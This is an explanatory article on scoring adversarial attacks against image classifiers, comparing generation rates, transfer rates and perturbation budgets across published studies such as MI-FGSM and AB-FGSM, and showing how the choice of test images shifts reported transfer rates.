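# Generation rate, transfer rate and perturbation size in the scoring of adversarial attacks

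## How an attack is made on one model and tried on another

An adversarial attack on an image classifier alters a picture slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong. Researchers score such attacks mostly by how often the altered pictures fool the model the attacker used to make them, and how often they fool a different model that the attacker could not look inside. Some papers call these the generation rate and the transfer rate. Most of this work also limits the size of the alteration, because anyone can defeat a classifier with a large enough change, such as painting the whole picture black.

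### Classifiers and adversarial examples

A digital colour photograph is a list of numbers from 0 to 255, with three for each pixel (red, green and blue). At 299 by 299 pixels, a common size in this research, the list has 268,203 entries. An image classifier turns that list into a probability for every category it has learned, then labels the image with the most probable one. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write this as $C(x) = \arg\max_i F(x)_i$, where $x$ is the image and $F(x)_i$ is the probability of category $i$. Many of the experiments use ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, which are fine enough to separate breeds of sled dog.

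Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took photographs that AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, labelled correctly, and searched for the smallest change that would make it label them "ostrich". The changes averaged less than 2 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale, which is very hard to see. Random changes of that size would have had almost no effect. In the paper's tests on handwritten digits, a classifier still labelled 51% of images correctly when noise made the digits hardly readable, but it labelled none correctly after deliberate changes about one-sixteenth as strong.

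The perturbation is the difference between the altered image and the original. An attack can fail, but the usual terms don't show this. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) say that none of their methods is guaranteed to make a model misclassify an image, yet they call every output an "adversarial image". "Altered image" is a safer name for an attack's output until someone has checked whether it fools a model.

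An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, $C(x') \neq y$, where $x'$ is the altered image and $y$ the true label. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives a particular wrong label $t$ that the attacker chose in advance, $C(x') = t$. The untargeted goal is easier, but on ImageNet it can produce uninteresting errors, such as mistaking one breed of sled dog for another. Kurakin and colleagues therefore also targeted the class to which the model gave the lowest probability, to produce larger errors, such as labelling a dog as an aeroplane. Most of the rates that papers compare are for untargeted attacks.

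### What the attacker can see

With white-box access, the attacker has the whole model, including its parameters, which are the numbers set during training. The attacker mainly uses this access to compute the gradient of the loss. The loss is a number that classifiers learn by reducing, and it is large when the model gives the right answer a low probability. The usual choice is cross-entropy, $J(x, y) = -\log p(y \mid x)$. If the model gives the true label a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.11, and at a probability of 0.1 it is about 2.30. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ has one entry for each pixel value in the image, which is the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases. Developers train a model by adjusting its parameters to lower the loss on fixed images, whereas a white-box attacker keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the image to raise the loss.

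With black-box access the attacker has neither parameters nor gradients. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a review of more than a hundred attacks, divide the options by what the attacker can still observe. Some attacks query the model and read off its output scores, and others manage with the labels alone. A transfer attack does without queries. The attacker makes the altered images on a surrogate model, one that is open to inspection, and then submits them to the target model and hopes. (A targeted attack aims at a label. The target model is the model under attack, whatever the aim.)

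Images altered to fool one model can sometimes fool another. Szegedy and colleagues altered images to fool a small digit-reading network with two hidden layers of 100 units each, and every altered image fooled it. They then gave the same images to a separately trained network with layers of 200 units, and 6.6% fooled it. Of the images made to fool the larger network, 20.3% fooled the smaller one. Both rates are low, but stronger random noise fooled neither network.

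### Measuring the alteration

If an attack changes an image's three pixel values from (100, 150, 200) to (103, 146, 200), the perturbation is (3, −4, 0).

The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value:

$$\|x' - x\|_\infty = \max_i |x'_i - x_i|$$

Here it is 4. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes:

$$\|x' - x\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i (x'_i - x_i)^2}$$

The L2 norm here is $\sqrt{9 + 16 + 0} = 5$. Every nonzero change adds to the L2 norm, whereas the L-infinity norm depends only on the largest change.

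The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest perturbation an attack may use. Under an L-infinity budget, each value may move up or down by as much as ε, and any number of values may change. With ε = 4, the example is within the budget, and so is a perturbation of (4, −4, 4), which has the same L-infinity norm but an L2 norm of about 6.9. With ε = 3, the change to the example's second value exceeds the budget, so the attack has to change that value from 146 to 147. Attack papers call this clipping. Clipping also keeps every value between 0 and 255, so under a budget of 16, a value of 250 can rise only to 255.

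L2 limits need more care because they depend on the size of the picture. If an attack changes all $N$ values by ε, the L-infinity norm is ε and the L2 norm is $\epsilon\sqrt{N}$. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) therefore sets its L2 limit at $16\sqrt{N}$ to match an L-infinity limit of 16. Papers that rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1 write that L-infinity limit as 16/255.

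### One step, many steps, momentum

There are two ways to bring size into an attack. Szegedy and colleagues set out to minimise it: find the smallest perturbation, by the L2 norm, that makes the model output the chosen label. What such a search yields is a size. The attacks that dominate transfer research start from a fixed budget and push the loss as high as they can inside it:

$$\max_{x'} J(x', y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

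When the researcher sets the maximum perturbation size in advance, the attack either succeeds or fails. Dong and colleagues left attacks that minimise the perturbation out of their comparison because such attacks cannot keep it within a set limit.

The simplest of the fixed-budget attacks is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

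$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y))$$

The attacker computes the gradient once and moves each pixel value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. Suppose the gradient for the three-value image is (0.2, −0.5, 0.1) and ε is 4. The signs are plus, minus, plus, so the altered image is (104, 146, 204). The third value moves as far as the second, though the loss is only a fifth as sensitive to it.

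Discarding the magnitudes would be the best possible move under an L-infinity limit if the loss were a straight-line function of the pixel values. Each value would then add ε times the absolute size of its gradient entry to the loss, for a total of 4 × (0.2 + 0.5 + 0.1) = 3.2 in the example. This total grows with the number of values while the L-infinity norm stays the same, so tiny changes to a photograph's quarter of a million values can add up to a large change in the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed this as the reason adversarial examples exist. For logistic regression, a very simple classifier, the one-step answer is exact. Their logistic regression model distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%, and FGSM raised that to 99% with a budget of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

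In a deep network the straight line is only an approximation, and it gets worse as the image moves. Kurakin and colleagues took the obvious remedy, which was to split the move into small steps and compute the gradient afresh at each one. They called this the basic iterative method; most later papers call it I-FGSM:

$$x'_0 = x, \qquad x'_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{x'_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x'_t, y))\}$$

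Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}$ brings any value more than ε from the original back within that limit. With a step size of 1, the first step changes the three-value image to (101, 149, 201). Suppose the gradient there is (0.3, −0.6, −0.1). The third entry has changed sign, so the second step gives (102, 148, 200), which returns the third value to where it began. FGSM takes only one step, so it cannot make this correction. I-FGSM can therefore change some pixel values by less than ε.

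The momentum form, MI-FGSM, gives each step a memory of the earlier ones. Dong and colleagues keep a running total $g$ of past gradients, starting from zero, and step in the direction of its sign:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu \cdot g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x'_t, y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x'_t, y)\|_1}, \qquad x'_{t+1} = x'_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

The denominator is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Dividing by it keeps a step with an unusually large gradient from dominating the total. The decay factor $\mu$ sets how much of the previous total carries over to the next step. At $\mu = 0$ nothing carries over, and the method reduces to I-FGSM. At $\mu = 1$, the usual setting, the total is a plain sum of all the scaled gradients so far. In the example, the third entry of the scaled gradient is 0.1/0.8 = 0.125 on the first step and −0.1/1.0 = −0.1 on the second. The running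 total is 0.025, which is still positive, so MI-FGSM moves to (102, 148, 202), whereas I-FGSM reversed direction on the third entry. Setting the step size to ε divided by the number of steps keeps the result within the budget without clipping to ε.

MI-FGSM won both the untargeted and the targeted attack contests at the 2017 NIPS conference, and later methods built on it. Wang and colleagues still use it in 2026 as the default base for several families of attacks in their benchmark.

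### The test in four steps

Dong and colleagues' experiment has been a pattern for later ones. They first chose 1,000 ImageNet photographs that all seven models in the study labelled correctly, because counting pictures that a model already gets wrong as successes would overstate the attack's success rate.

Second, they altered every image using a surrogate model. In one run the surrogate was Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier from Google. They ran the MI-FGSM attack for 10 steps, with a decay factor of 1 and a perturbation budget of 16.

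Third, they put the altered images back through Inception v3 to see which ones fooled it. With MI-FGSM, all 1,000 did. The check is needed even when the attacker has used the surrogate's gradients, because FGSM under the same budget fooled Inception v3 on only 72.3% of the images, leaving 277 that failed. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, call an image that has not yet been checked a "candidate" adversarial image and reserve "misclassified adversarial image" for one that has passed. Researchers differ on whether the images that fail should also be tried on the second model.

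The attacker then tries the altered images on models that were not used to make them, without computing new gradients or making adjustments for the new models. Of the MI-FGSM images made on Inception v3, 48.8% fooled its successor, Inception v4, and 35.6% fooled ResNet-152, a network with a different design.

The same batch of images therefore scores 100% in the third step and either 48.8% or 35.6% in the fourth, depending on the target. Averaging 100% and 48.8% gives 74.4%, which is not the score for either Inception model. Both steps count the same kind of event, a classifier giving a wrong label to an altered picture, so the first question is why they need separate scores.

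The second question is about perturbation size, which neither score records. Every attack in the experiment worked under the same limit of 16, but perturbations within a limit can still differ in size. Under a limit of 4, for example, (3, −4, 0) and (4, −4, 4) are both allowed, and if both fool the model they count the same. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) complained that evaluations of transfer attacks measured transfer and largely overlooked stealthiness, meaning how hard an alteration is for people or detectors to notice. Some attack papers deliberately set perturbation size aside because transfer is their subject. Whether a score may do that once everyone has agreed on a limit depends on what the limit does and doesn't control.

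## Generation rate and transfer rate as defined in attack papers

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) reports both rates, under the names "success rate" and "transferability". Papernot and colleagues attacked image classifiers that companies ran online, with only black-box access. They submitted their own images and used the labels they got back to train a surrogate model, the "substitute". Then they altered images with FGSM to fool the substitute and submitted them to the target model, the "oracle". The success rate was the share of altered images that the substitute misclassified, and transferability was the share that the oracle misclassified.

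One oracle came from MetaMind, a company that trained classifiers automatically on customers' data. The researchers uploaded handwritten digits, and the resulting classifier labelled 94.97% of a validation set correctly. They built two substitutes for it, one starting from 150 digits in the standard MNIST test set and the other from 100 digits that they drew with a laptop trackpad. The substitutes labelled only 81.20% and 67.00% of test digits correctly, but most of the altered digits made on them still transferred. With a budget of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the oracle misclassified 84.24% of those made on the first substitute and 78.72% of those made on the second.

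On traffic signs, with the same budget, FGSM fooled the substitutes on more than 98.98% of images and the oracle on 64.24% to 69.03%. The gap was far wider in another test, where Papernot and colleagues hardened their own digit oracle by training it on altered images. FGSM with a budget of 0.3 still fooled the substitute on 93.55% of images but the oracle on only 1.31%, so an attacker who measured just the first rate would have expected the attack to work.

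The digit experiments used altered versions of all 10,000 test images, including images that the models misread before any alteration. An attack that changed nothing would have had a success rate of about 19% on the first substitute, which misread about that share of unaltered digits. Later definitions avoid this problem by counting only clean-correct images, which are those a model classifies correctly before they are altered.

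### The AB-FGSM definitions

Wang, Liu and Chang (2021) used the names "generation rate" and "transfer rate" in *Generalizing Adversarial Examples by AdaBelief Optimizer*, which introduced an attack called AB-FGSM. The attack is a version of I-FGSM that borrows its update rule from AdaBelief, an algorithm for training neural networks. An expanded version of the paper followed in 2022 with fuller definitions, which start from one formula:

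$$\text{success rate} = \frac{\text{number of misclassified images}}{\text{number of correctly classified images}}$$

The generation rate is the share of images that the surrogate misclassifies after the attack alters them. The denominator must be the images the surrogate classified correctly before the attack, because an attack that always fooled it would leave no correctly classified images afterwards to divide by. For example, if the surrogate labels 1,000 photographs correctly and the attack makes it mislabel 985 of them, the generation rate is 98.5%.

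The transfer rate has a different numerator and denominator. The denominator is the number of adversarial examples, and the numerator is the number of those that fool a new model. This leaves open whether an altered image that failed to fool the surrogate still counts as an adversarial example. Let $D$ be the surrogate's clean-correct images, $S$ the ones among them whose altered versions fool the surrogate, and $g$ the target model. If only the successes count, the rate is

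$$\text{transfer rate} = \frac{|\{x \in S : g(x') \neq y\}|}{|S|}$$

and if every altered image counts, it is

$$\text{unfiltered target error rate} = \frac{|\{x \in D : g(x') \neq y\}|}{|D|}$$

When the generation rate is 100%, $S$ and $D$ contain the same images, so the two formulas give the same answer. At lower generation rates, the answers can differ.

The 2022 wording favours the first formula, because the same passage equates misclassified images with adversarial examples. The 2021 version suggests otherwise, since Wang, Liu and Chang defined both rates there as the number of adversarial samples divided by the number of all samples. The ImageNet transfer figures for single surrogates are also identical in the two versions, even though some of the generation rates changed. For one attack on Inception-ResNet v2, the generation rate went from 99.0% to 99.7%, which would also have changed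 the denominator of the transfer rate if it counted only successes.

### Five attacks on six models

Both versions compare AB-FGSM with I-FGSM, MI-FGSM and two related attacks, NI-FGSM and AI-FGSM. NI-FGSM computes the gradient at the point where momentum is about to carry the current image. AI-FGSM takes its update rule from Adam, another training algorithm. Each attack ran for 10 steps in the main comparisons, and the authors scored the attacks only by success because they were studying transfer, not perturbation size.

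The ImageNet test used 1,000 photographs, a budget of 16 and six models. Inception v3, Inception v4, Inception-ResNet v2 and ResNet-101 had ordinary training. The other two were versions of Inception v3 with adversarial training, which means they were trained on altered images to resist them. One of these was trained on images made with an ensemble of three models. The 2022 version added CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, with a budget of 8 and six other models. In each collection, each of the four ordinary models served in turn as the surrogate, with the other five models as targets.

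With Inception v3 as the surrogate, the results in per cent were:

| Model tested | I-FGSM | AI-FGSM | MI-FGSM | NI-FGSM | AB-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, the surrogate (generation rate) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Inception v4 | 24.7 | 44.7 | 51.4 | 53.7 | 55.2 |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 17.5 | 38.5 | 46.0 | 43.7 | 51.2 |
| ResNet-101 | 21.4 | 37.4 | 44.1 | 42.3 | 47.3 |
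| Inception v3, ensemble adversarial training | 26.1 | 33.2 | 35.3 | 34.4 | 34.6 |
| Inception v3, adversarial training | 19.5 | 28.8 | 33.8 | 30.5 | 39.0 |

The five attacks have the same generation rate, but AB-FGSM's images fooled Inception v4 55.2% of the time, more than twice as often as I-FGSM's (24.7%). The uncertainty about the denominator doesn't affect this comparison, because every altered image fooled the surrogate.

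The differences among the better attacks are small. AB-FGSM beats NI-FGSM on Inception v4 by 1.5 percentage points, or 15 images in 1,000, and loses narrowly to MI-FGSM on the model with ensemble adversarial training. Dong and colleagues had run MI-FGSM between the same two Inception models with the same budget, number of steps and decay factor but different photographs, and got 48.8% where this table has 51.4%. That 2.6-point gap is wider than AB-FGSM's lead over NI-FGSM, so the order of the top few attacks might well change with another set of images, though I-FGSM's last place is much less likely to change.

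Swapping the surrogate and target also changes the transfer rates. With Inception v4 as the surrogate and Inception v3 as the target, they range from 38.5% to 72.2%, and each of the five attacks has a higher rate than in the opposite direction. Across all four ImageNet surrogates, generation rates stay between 98.5% and 100%, while transfer rates range from 17.5% to 76.6%.

Generation rates vary a little more on CIFAR-10, where the two scores can rank a pair of attacks in opposite orders. With ResNet-18 as the surrogate, I-FGSM has a generation rate of 97.96% and MI-FGSM 95.81%. On the target VGG-13, I-FGSM's images succeed 50.82% of the time and MI-FGSM's 62.80%. MI-FGSM transfers better whether the denominator is all altered images or only those that fooled ResNet-18. If the reported figures count all altered images, then among those that fooled ResNet-18, I-FGSM's rate is at most 51.9%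 and MI-FGSM's at least 61.2%. A high generation rate does not necessarily mean poor transfer, since AB-FGSM has the highest rate on both ResNet-18 (98.51%) and VGG-13 (63.85%).

### Attacking several models at once

The authors also made images on an ensemble, which combines the outputs of several models into one prediction. They left out one of the six models, attacked the other five together, and tried the images on the model they had left out. The generation rate is then the share of images that fool the combined prediction, so an image can count as a success without fooling all five members. After repeating this for each of the six ImageNet models, they averaged the results, again in per cent:

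| Attack | Average generation rate | Average transfer rate to the held-out model |
|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 97.2 | 37.8 |
| NI-FGSM | 98.4 | 44.6 |
| AI-FGSM | 96.7 | 51.7 |
| MI-FGSM | 96.9 | 59.1 |
| AB-FGSM | 98.6 | 66.3 |

The generation rates span 1.9 points and the transfer rates 28.5. NI-FGSM comes second on generation and fourth on transfer.

The averages also combine easy targets with hard ones. AB-FGSM's 66.3% average includes 85.2% on Inception v3 and 36.5% and 38.7% on the two models with adversarial training. Only the result on ResNet-101, 69.7%, was close to the average. The split is more extreme on CIFAR-10, where the attacks fooled the four ordinary held-out models on 77% to 98% of images and the two hardened ones on 9% to 12%.

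Those CIFAR-10 ensemble figures have two decimal places, which is enough to work out the denominator. With ResNet-18 held out, NI-FGSM has a generation rate of 96.45% and a transfer rate of 87.79%, which correspond to 924 and 841 images out of 958. If the transfer rate were a percentage of only the 924 images that fooled the ensemble, the nearest possible values would be 87.77% and 87.88%. The other four attacks' rates in that column also correspond to whole numbers of images out of 958. With VGG-13, DenseNet or GoogLeNet held out, the same calculation works with totals of 956, 959 and 952 respectively. The transfer rate in this table is therefore a percentage of all altered images, whether or not they fooled the surrogate. The ImageNet figures are too coarse for the same check.

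### Other names for the same rates

"Attack success rate" is the most general term, and papers use it for success on either model. In their 2026 benchmark, Wang, Ge and colleagues define it as the share of all adversarial examples that the target misclassifies, whether or not they fool the surrogate. In one row of their results, FGSM fooled the surrogate, ResNet-50, on 49.2% of images and a target, VGG-16, on 54.6%. The second figure can exceed the first only if it includes images that VGG-16 misclassified and ResNet-50 classified correctly.

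"Fooling rate" has at least three meanings. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) defines it as $Q/P$, where $P$ is the number of adversarial examples that fool the surrogate and $Q$ is the number of those that also fool the target. The survey's glossary, a page earlier, defines it as the percentage of images that the target misclassifies.

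*NAG* (Mopuri, Ojha and colleagues, 2017) defines fooling a model as changing its label for an image, whatever the true label is. A perturbation that corrects a mistake therefore counts as a success. The paper studies universal perturbations, which are single patterns that an attacker can add to any image, and uses "fooling rate" for both the surrogate and the target. Patterns made on a classifier called CaffeNet had an average fooling rate of 96.44% on CaffeNet and 79.25% on another classifier, VGG-F.

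Papers can count a targeted attack as successful when the model gives any wrong label, or only when it gives the chosen one. *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (Inkawhich, Liang et al., 2020) reports both scores for attacks transferred from DenseNet-121 to VGG-19. One version of the attack made VGG-19 wrong on 91.9% of images and produced the chosen label on 21.7%. Another made it wrong on 81.2% but produced the chosen label on 29.0%. These percentages cover all altered images whose originals both models classified correctly. The paper also gives an untargeted and a targeted transfer rate, uTR and tTR, which cover only images on which the attack had succeeded against the surrogate model.

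*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports white-box attack success rate (WASR) and transfer attack success rate (TASR), both computed on 500 images that every model in the comparison classified correctly. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a perturbation budget of 16, PGD, essentially I-FGSM from a random starting point, had a WASR of 100% and an average TASR of 6.2%.

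They also divide TASR by the target's own WASR to account for targets that are hard to fool by any means. In one test, PGD images made on a hardened model fooled a hardened ResNet-50 only 7.4% of the time. A white-box attack on that ResNet-50 succeeded 32.2% of the time, so the normalised rate is 0.23.

*Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2022) uses TASR differently, to mean targeted attack success rate, the share of images to which the target model gives the attacker's chosen label. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) called that share the "matching rate".

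| Name | Used by | What it counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | Papernot and colleagues | Images the surrogate gets wrong | All altered images |
| Transferability | Papernot and colleagues | Images the target gets wrong | All altered images |
| Attack success rate | Wang, Ge and colleagues | Images the target gets wrong | All altered images |
| Fooling rate | Gu and colleagues | Images the target gets wrong | Those that fooled the surrogate (the glossary omits this condition) |
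| Fooling rate | Mopuri and colleagues | Images whose label changes, on either model | All altered images |
| uTR | Inkawhich and colleagues | Images the target gets wrong | Those that fooled the surrogate |
| tTR | Inkawhich and colleagues | Images the target gives the chosen label | Those that succeeded on the surrogate |
| WASR | Wang, Zheng and colleagues | Images the attacked model gets wrong, with white-box access | All altered images, clean-correct on every model |
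| TASR (transfer) | Wang, Zheng and colleagues | Images the target gets wrong | All altered images, clean-correct on every model |
| TASR (targeted) | *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* | Images the target gives the chosen label | All altered images |
| Matching rate | *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* | Images the target gives the chosen label | All altered images |

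## How the choice of images changes the transfer rate

Two papers can report different transfer rates for the same attack on the same pair of models because they count different images. The choice of images can change the rate by about 20 percentage points, far more than the 1.5 points by which AB-FGSM beat NI-FGSM on Inception v4.

### The link between the two rates

Suppose both models classify every original image correctly, so any error after the attack comes from the alteration. Let $g$ now stand for the generation rate (in the earlier formulas it was the target model) and $\tau$ for the transfer rate. A share $1-g$ of the altered images fails to fool the surrogate, but some of those may still fool the target. Let $\rho$ be the target's error rate on them. Every altered image that fools the target either fooled the surrogate or didn't, so the two groups add up:

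$$\text{unfiltered target error rate} = g\tau + (1-g)\rho$$

The first term is the share of all images that fool both models, and the second is the share that fool only the target.

Here is an invented case with 1,000 images:

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Images that fool the surrogate | 650 | 1,000 |
| Images that fool both models | 364 | 400 |
| Images that fool only the target | 35 | 0 |
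| Transfer rate | 56% | 40% |
| Unfiltered target error rate | 39.9% | 40% |

For attack A, $g$ is 0.65, $\tau$ is 364/650 = 0.56 and $\rho$ is 35/350 = 0.10, so the unfiltered rate is 0.65 × 0.56 + 0.35 × 0.10 = 0.399. Attack A leads by 16 percentage points on the transfer rate but trails by one image on the unfiltered rate.

Which attack is better depends on whether the attacker can choose the pictures. An attacker with many to choose from can test them on the surrogate, discard the failures and submit the rest. With attack A, 56 of every 100 submissions would then succeed. But an attacker who has 1,000 particular pictures and wants as many as possible to fool the target gains nothing from A.

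The two attacks' transfer rates are also computed on different images. The 650 images on which attack A succeeded against the surrogate may be easier than the rest. Suppose 380 of attack B's 400 successes on the target are among those 650 images. Then B's rate on them is 58.5%, which is higher than A's, and A's 16-point lead comes entirely from leaving out the images it failed on.

The unfiltered rate is a weighted average of $\tau$ and $\rho$, so it lies between them. It can exceed the transfer rate only if images that failed on the surrogate fool the target more often than images that succeeded. That would be odd, so when a paper reports a higher unfiltered rate, it is worth checking whether both models classified all the originals correctly.

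### Both measures on the same models

Kurakin and colleagues published both a transfer rate and an unfiltered rate in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*. They drew 1,000 ImageNet images at random, altered them using a surrogate model with a perturbation budget of 16, and tested them on another model. The transfer rate covers only the images that the surrogate classified correctly before they were altered and incorrectly afterward. The unfiltered rate covers all 1,000, including images that the models misclassified before they were altered.

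They used FGSM, the basic iterative method (I-FGSM) and the iterative least-likely-class method, which moves the image in small steps towards the class that the surrogate considers least probable. These are the results, in per cent, for two Inception v3 models that started training from different random parameters:

| Attack | Surrogate's error on altered images | Transfer rate | Unfiltered target error rate |
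|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 65 | 56 | 52 |
| Basic iterative | 78 | 46 | 51 |
| Iterative least-likely-class | 100 | 13 | 32 |

FGSM leads the basic iterative method by 10 points on the first measure and by 1 on the second. The least-likely-class method fools the surrogate most often but comes last on both measures, although its score more than doubles from the first to the second. The filter changes the size of the gaps in this study, but the three attacks finish in the same order on both measures in all twelve pairings of the four models tested.

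The least-likely-class result doesn't fit the formula. Nearly every altered image fooled the surrogate, so $g$ is about 1, the second term is about zero and the two rates should agree. They differ by 19 points because the formula assumes images that were classified correctly before the attack, and these images were chosen at random. Inception v3 classifies about 78% of unaltered ImageNet images correctly, so it would misclassify about 220 of the 1,000 without any attack.

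Those images need a term of their own. Let $e$ be the surrogate's error rate on unaltered images, and $\sigma$ the target's error rate on the altered versions of the images that the surrogate had already misread. Then

$$\text{unfiltered target error rate} = (1-e)\,[\,g\tau + (1-g)\rho\,] + e\sigma$$

where $g$, $\tau$ and $\rho$ now cover only the images that the surrogate classified correctly. With $e$ = 0.22, $g$ = 1 and $\tau$ = 0.13, the first part comes to about 0.10. The remaining 0.22 of the 0.32 has to come from the second part, which means that $\sigma$ is close to 1. In other words, the target misread nearly all of the 220 or so images that the surrogate had misread before the attack. The percentages are rounded and the sample need not contain exactly 220 such images, so the estimate is rough. But about two-thirds of the target's errors seem to have come from pictures that were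 already too hard for its twin.

An attack that had no effect on the target would have scored about 22% on the unfiltered measure, only about 10 points below the 32%.

This explanation can be checked because Kurakin and colleagues also scored the models by a more lenient rule, which counts an answer as correct if the true label is among the model's five most probable. Under that rule, the error rate on unaltered images drops from about 22% to about 6%. If ordinary errors cause the gap between the two measures, the gap should shrink too. For the least-likely-class method, the gap across the twelve pairings is 18 to 21 points under the strict rule and 4 to 7 under the lenient one, close to the error rate on unaltered images in both cases.

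With FGSM, the unfiltered rate of 52% is close to the 56% transfer rate partly by chance, since two effects nearly cancel. Many altered images failed to fool the surrogate, which lowers the unfiltered rate, while the ordinary errors raise it.

Even the filtered figures may include ordinary errors, because the filter checks the original image only on the surrogate. Suppose the two models share 170 of their 220 errors on unaltered images. The target would then misclassify 50 of the 780 images that the surrogate classifies correctly, or 6.4%, without any attack. That would be about half of the 13% transfer rate.

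### Errors the target would make anyway

The same suspicion applies to the lowest scores in the AB-FGSM experiments. On CIFAR-10, all five attacks scored about 9% to 12% against the two adversarially trained targets, whichever surrogate they used. In the ensemble test, these percentages correspond to 84 to 96 of 953 images for one target and 108 to 117 for the other.

One of these targets uses the training method from *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020), which gives extra weight to training images that are easy to attack. One model in that paper classified 88.59% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images correctly, for an error rate of 11.4%. The other target uses the method from *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021), which adds computer-generated images to the training set. That paper also lists a model trained with the first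 method, with an accuracy of 89.36% and an error rate of 10.6%.

An error rate of 10.6% on 953 images means 101 misclassified images, in the middle of the range that the attacks achieved. The scores of 9% to 12% are therefore about what an attack would score against these targets by submitting the images unaltered.

The attacks may still have had some effect. The AB-FGSM definitions count only images that the surrogate classified correctly, and those are probably easier than average for the target too. The target's ordinary error rate on them may be somewhat below 10.6%, with the attack responsible for the rest. Running the same 953 images through the target unaltered and subtracting the ones it gets wrong would show how many errors the attack caused.

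The AB-FGSM paper attributes the low rates to the targets' defences. If the targets would have made most of these errors without an attack, the defences worked even better than the rates suggest. In that case, there is also little point in ranking the attacks on these targets. On the one target where AB-FGSM came first, 96 of its images were misclassified, compared with 93 for the runners-up.

Neither defence makes a model immune to attack. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (Hitaj, Masi and colleagues, 2021) reports that the original geometry-aware model's accuracy fell to 59% under AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks. Its error rate was therefore 41%, about 30 points higher than on unaltered images. Gowal and colleagues' best model classified 66.10% of images correctly under strong attacks with a budget of 8. Attacks aimed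 directly at these models clearly reduce their accuracy, but it is hard to tell whether the transferred images did.

### Which images to leave out

The simplest remedy is to count only images that the target classifies correctly before the attack. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, did this in a study of 60 classifiers that tell manipulated pictures of faces from real ones. The attacks tried to make a detector label a fake as authentic. If $C_t$ is the set of fakes that the target detector $t$ catches before the attack, its score is

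$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{|\{x \in C_t : t \text{ labels } x' \text{ authentic}\}|}{|C_t|}$$

Excluding the errors a detector makes without an attack matters in this study because the success rates are low. Averaged over surrogates, the success rate was 7.21% for AutoAttack and 19.52% for the other attack. If a detector already missed 10% of fakes, counting those misses could have added more to AutoAttack's rate than the attack itself did.

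The drawback is that every target has its own set of images. A weak detector that catches only the crude fakes gets its score from crude fakes alone, while a better one also has to hold on to the subtle ones. The two scores then describe different pictures as well as different detectors. (This formula doesn't require an image to fool the surrogate either, so it gives an unfiltered target error rate on clean-correct images, not a transfer rate in the narrow sense.)

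A stricter rule, which Dong and colleagues followed, keeps only images that all the models classify correctly. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) applied this rule in their benchmark, TA-Bench, presented in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*. They randomly selected 5,000 ImageNet validation images that all their target models classified correctly, and promised to publish the file names so that others could test new attacks on the same images. The benchmark covers more than 30 attack methods and uses ten models of different designs as both surrogates and targets. The perturbation budget is 8 in the L-infinity norm or 5 in the L2 norm, with the L2 budget measured on a scale from 0 to 1.

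TA-Bench reports the target's accuracy on the altered images instead of an attack success rate. On its 5,000 images, this accuracy is 100% minus the unfiltered target error rate, so lower numbers mean stronger attacks. Li and colleagues chose accuracy because it makes future models easier to add. A new model will probably misclassify some of the 5,000 original images, and a proper success rate would then require dropping those images and recalculating every earlier result. The new model's accuracy can be added to the table without either step, but it will also reflect the model's ordinary errors, which the original selection of images had removed.

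The benchmark also prepares the altered images in the way each target normally would. A ResNet-50, for example, usually works on a picture that has been resized to 256 by 256 pixels and then cropped to 224 by 224. Many earlier tests skipped this step. When Li and colleagues included it, the targets' average accuracy on one set of I-FGSM images rose from 86.16% to 87.79%, so skipping it makes an attack look slightly stronger. The test includes this preparation because the attacker doesn't know how the target does it.

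Requiring every model to classify an image correctly removes many images. In *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021) applied this rule to seven ImageNet models, from the early AlexNet to two recent transformers. Only 19,025 of the 50,000 validation images (38%) passed. A single weak model can therefore determine which images are used to score all the others. The resulting rates are comparable across models, but they describe only the easier part of ImageNet, the images that even the weakest model classifies correctly.

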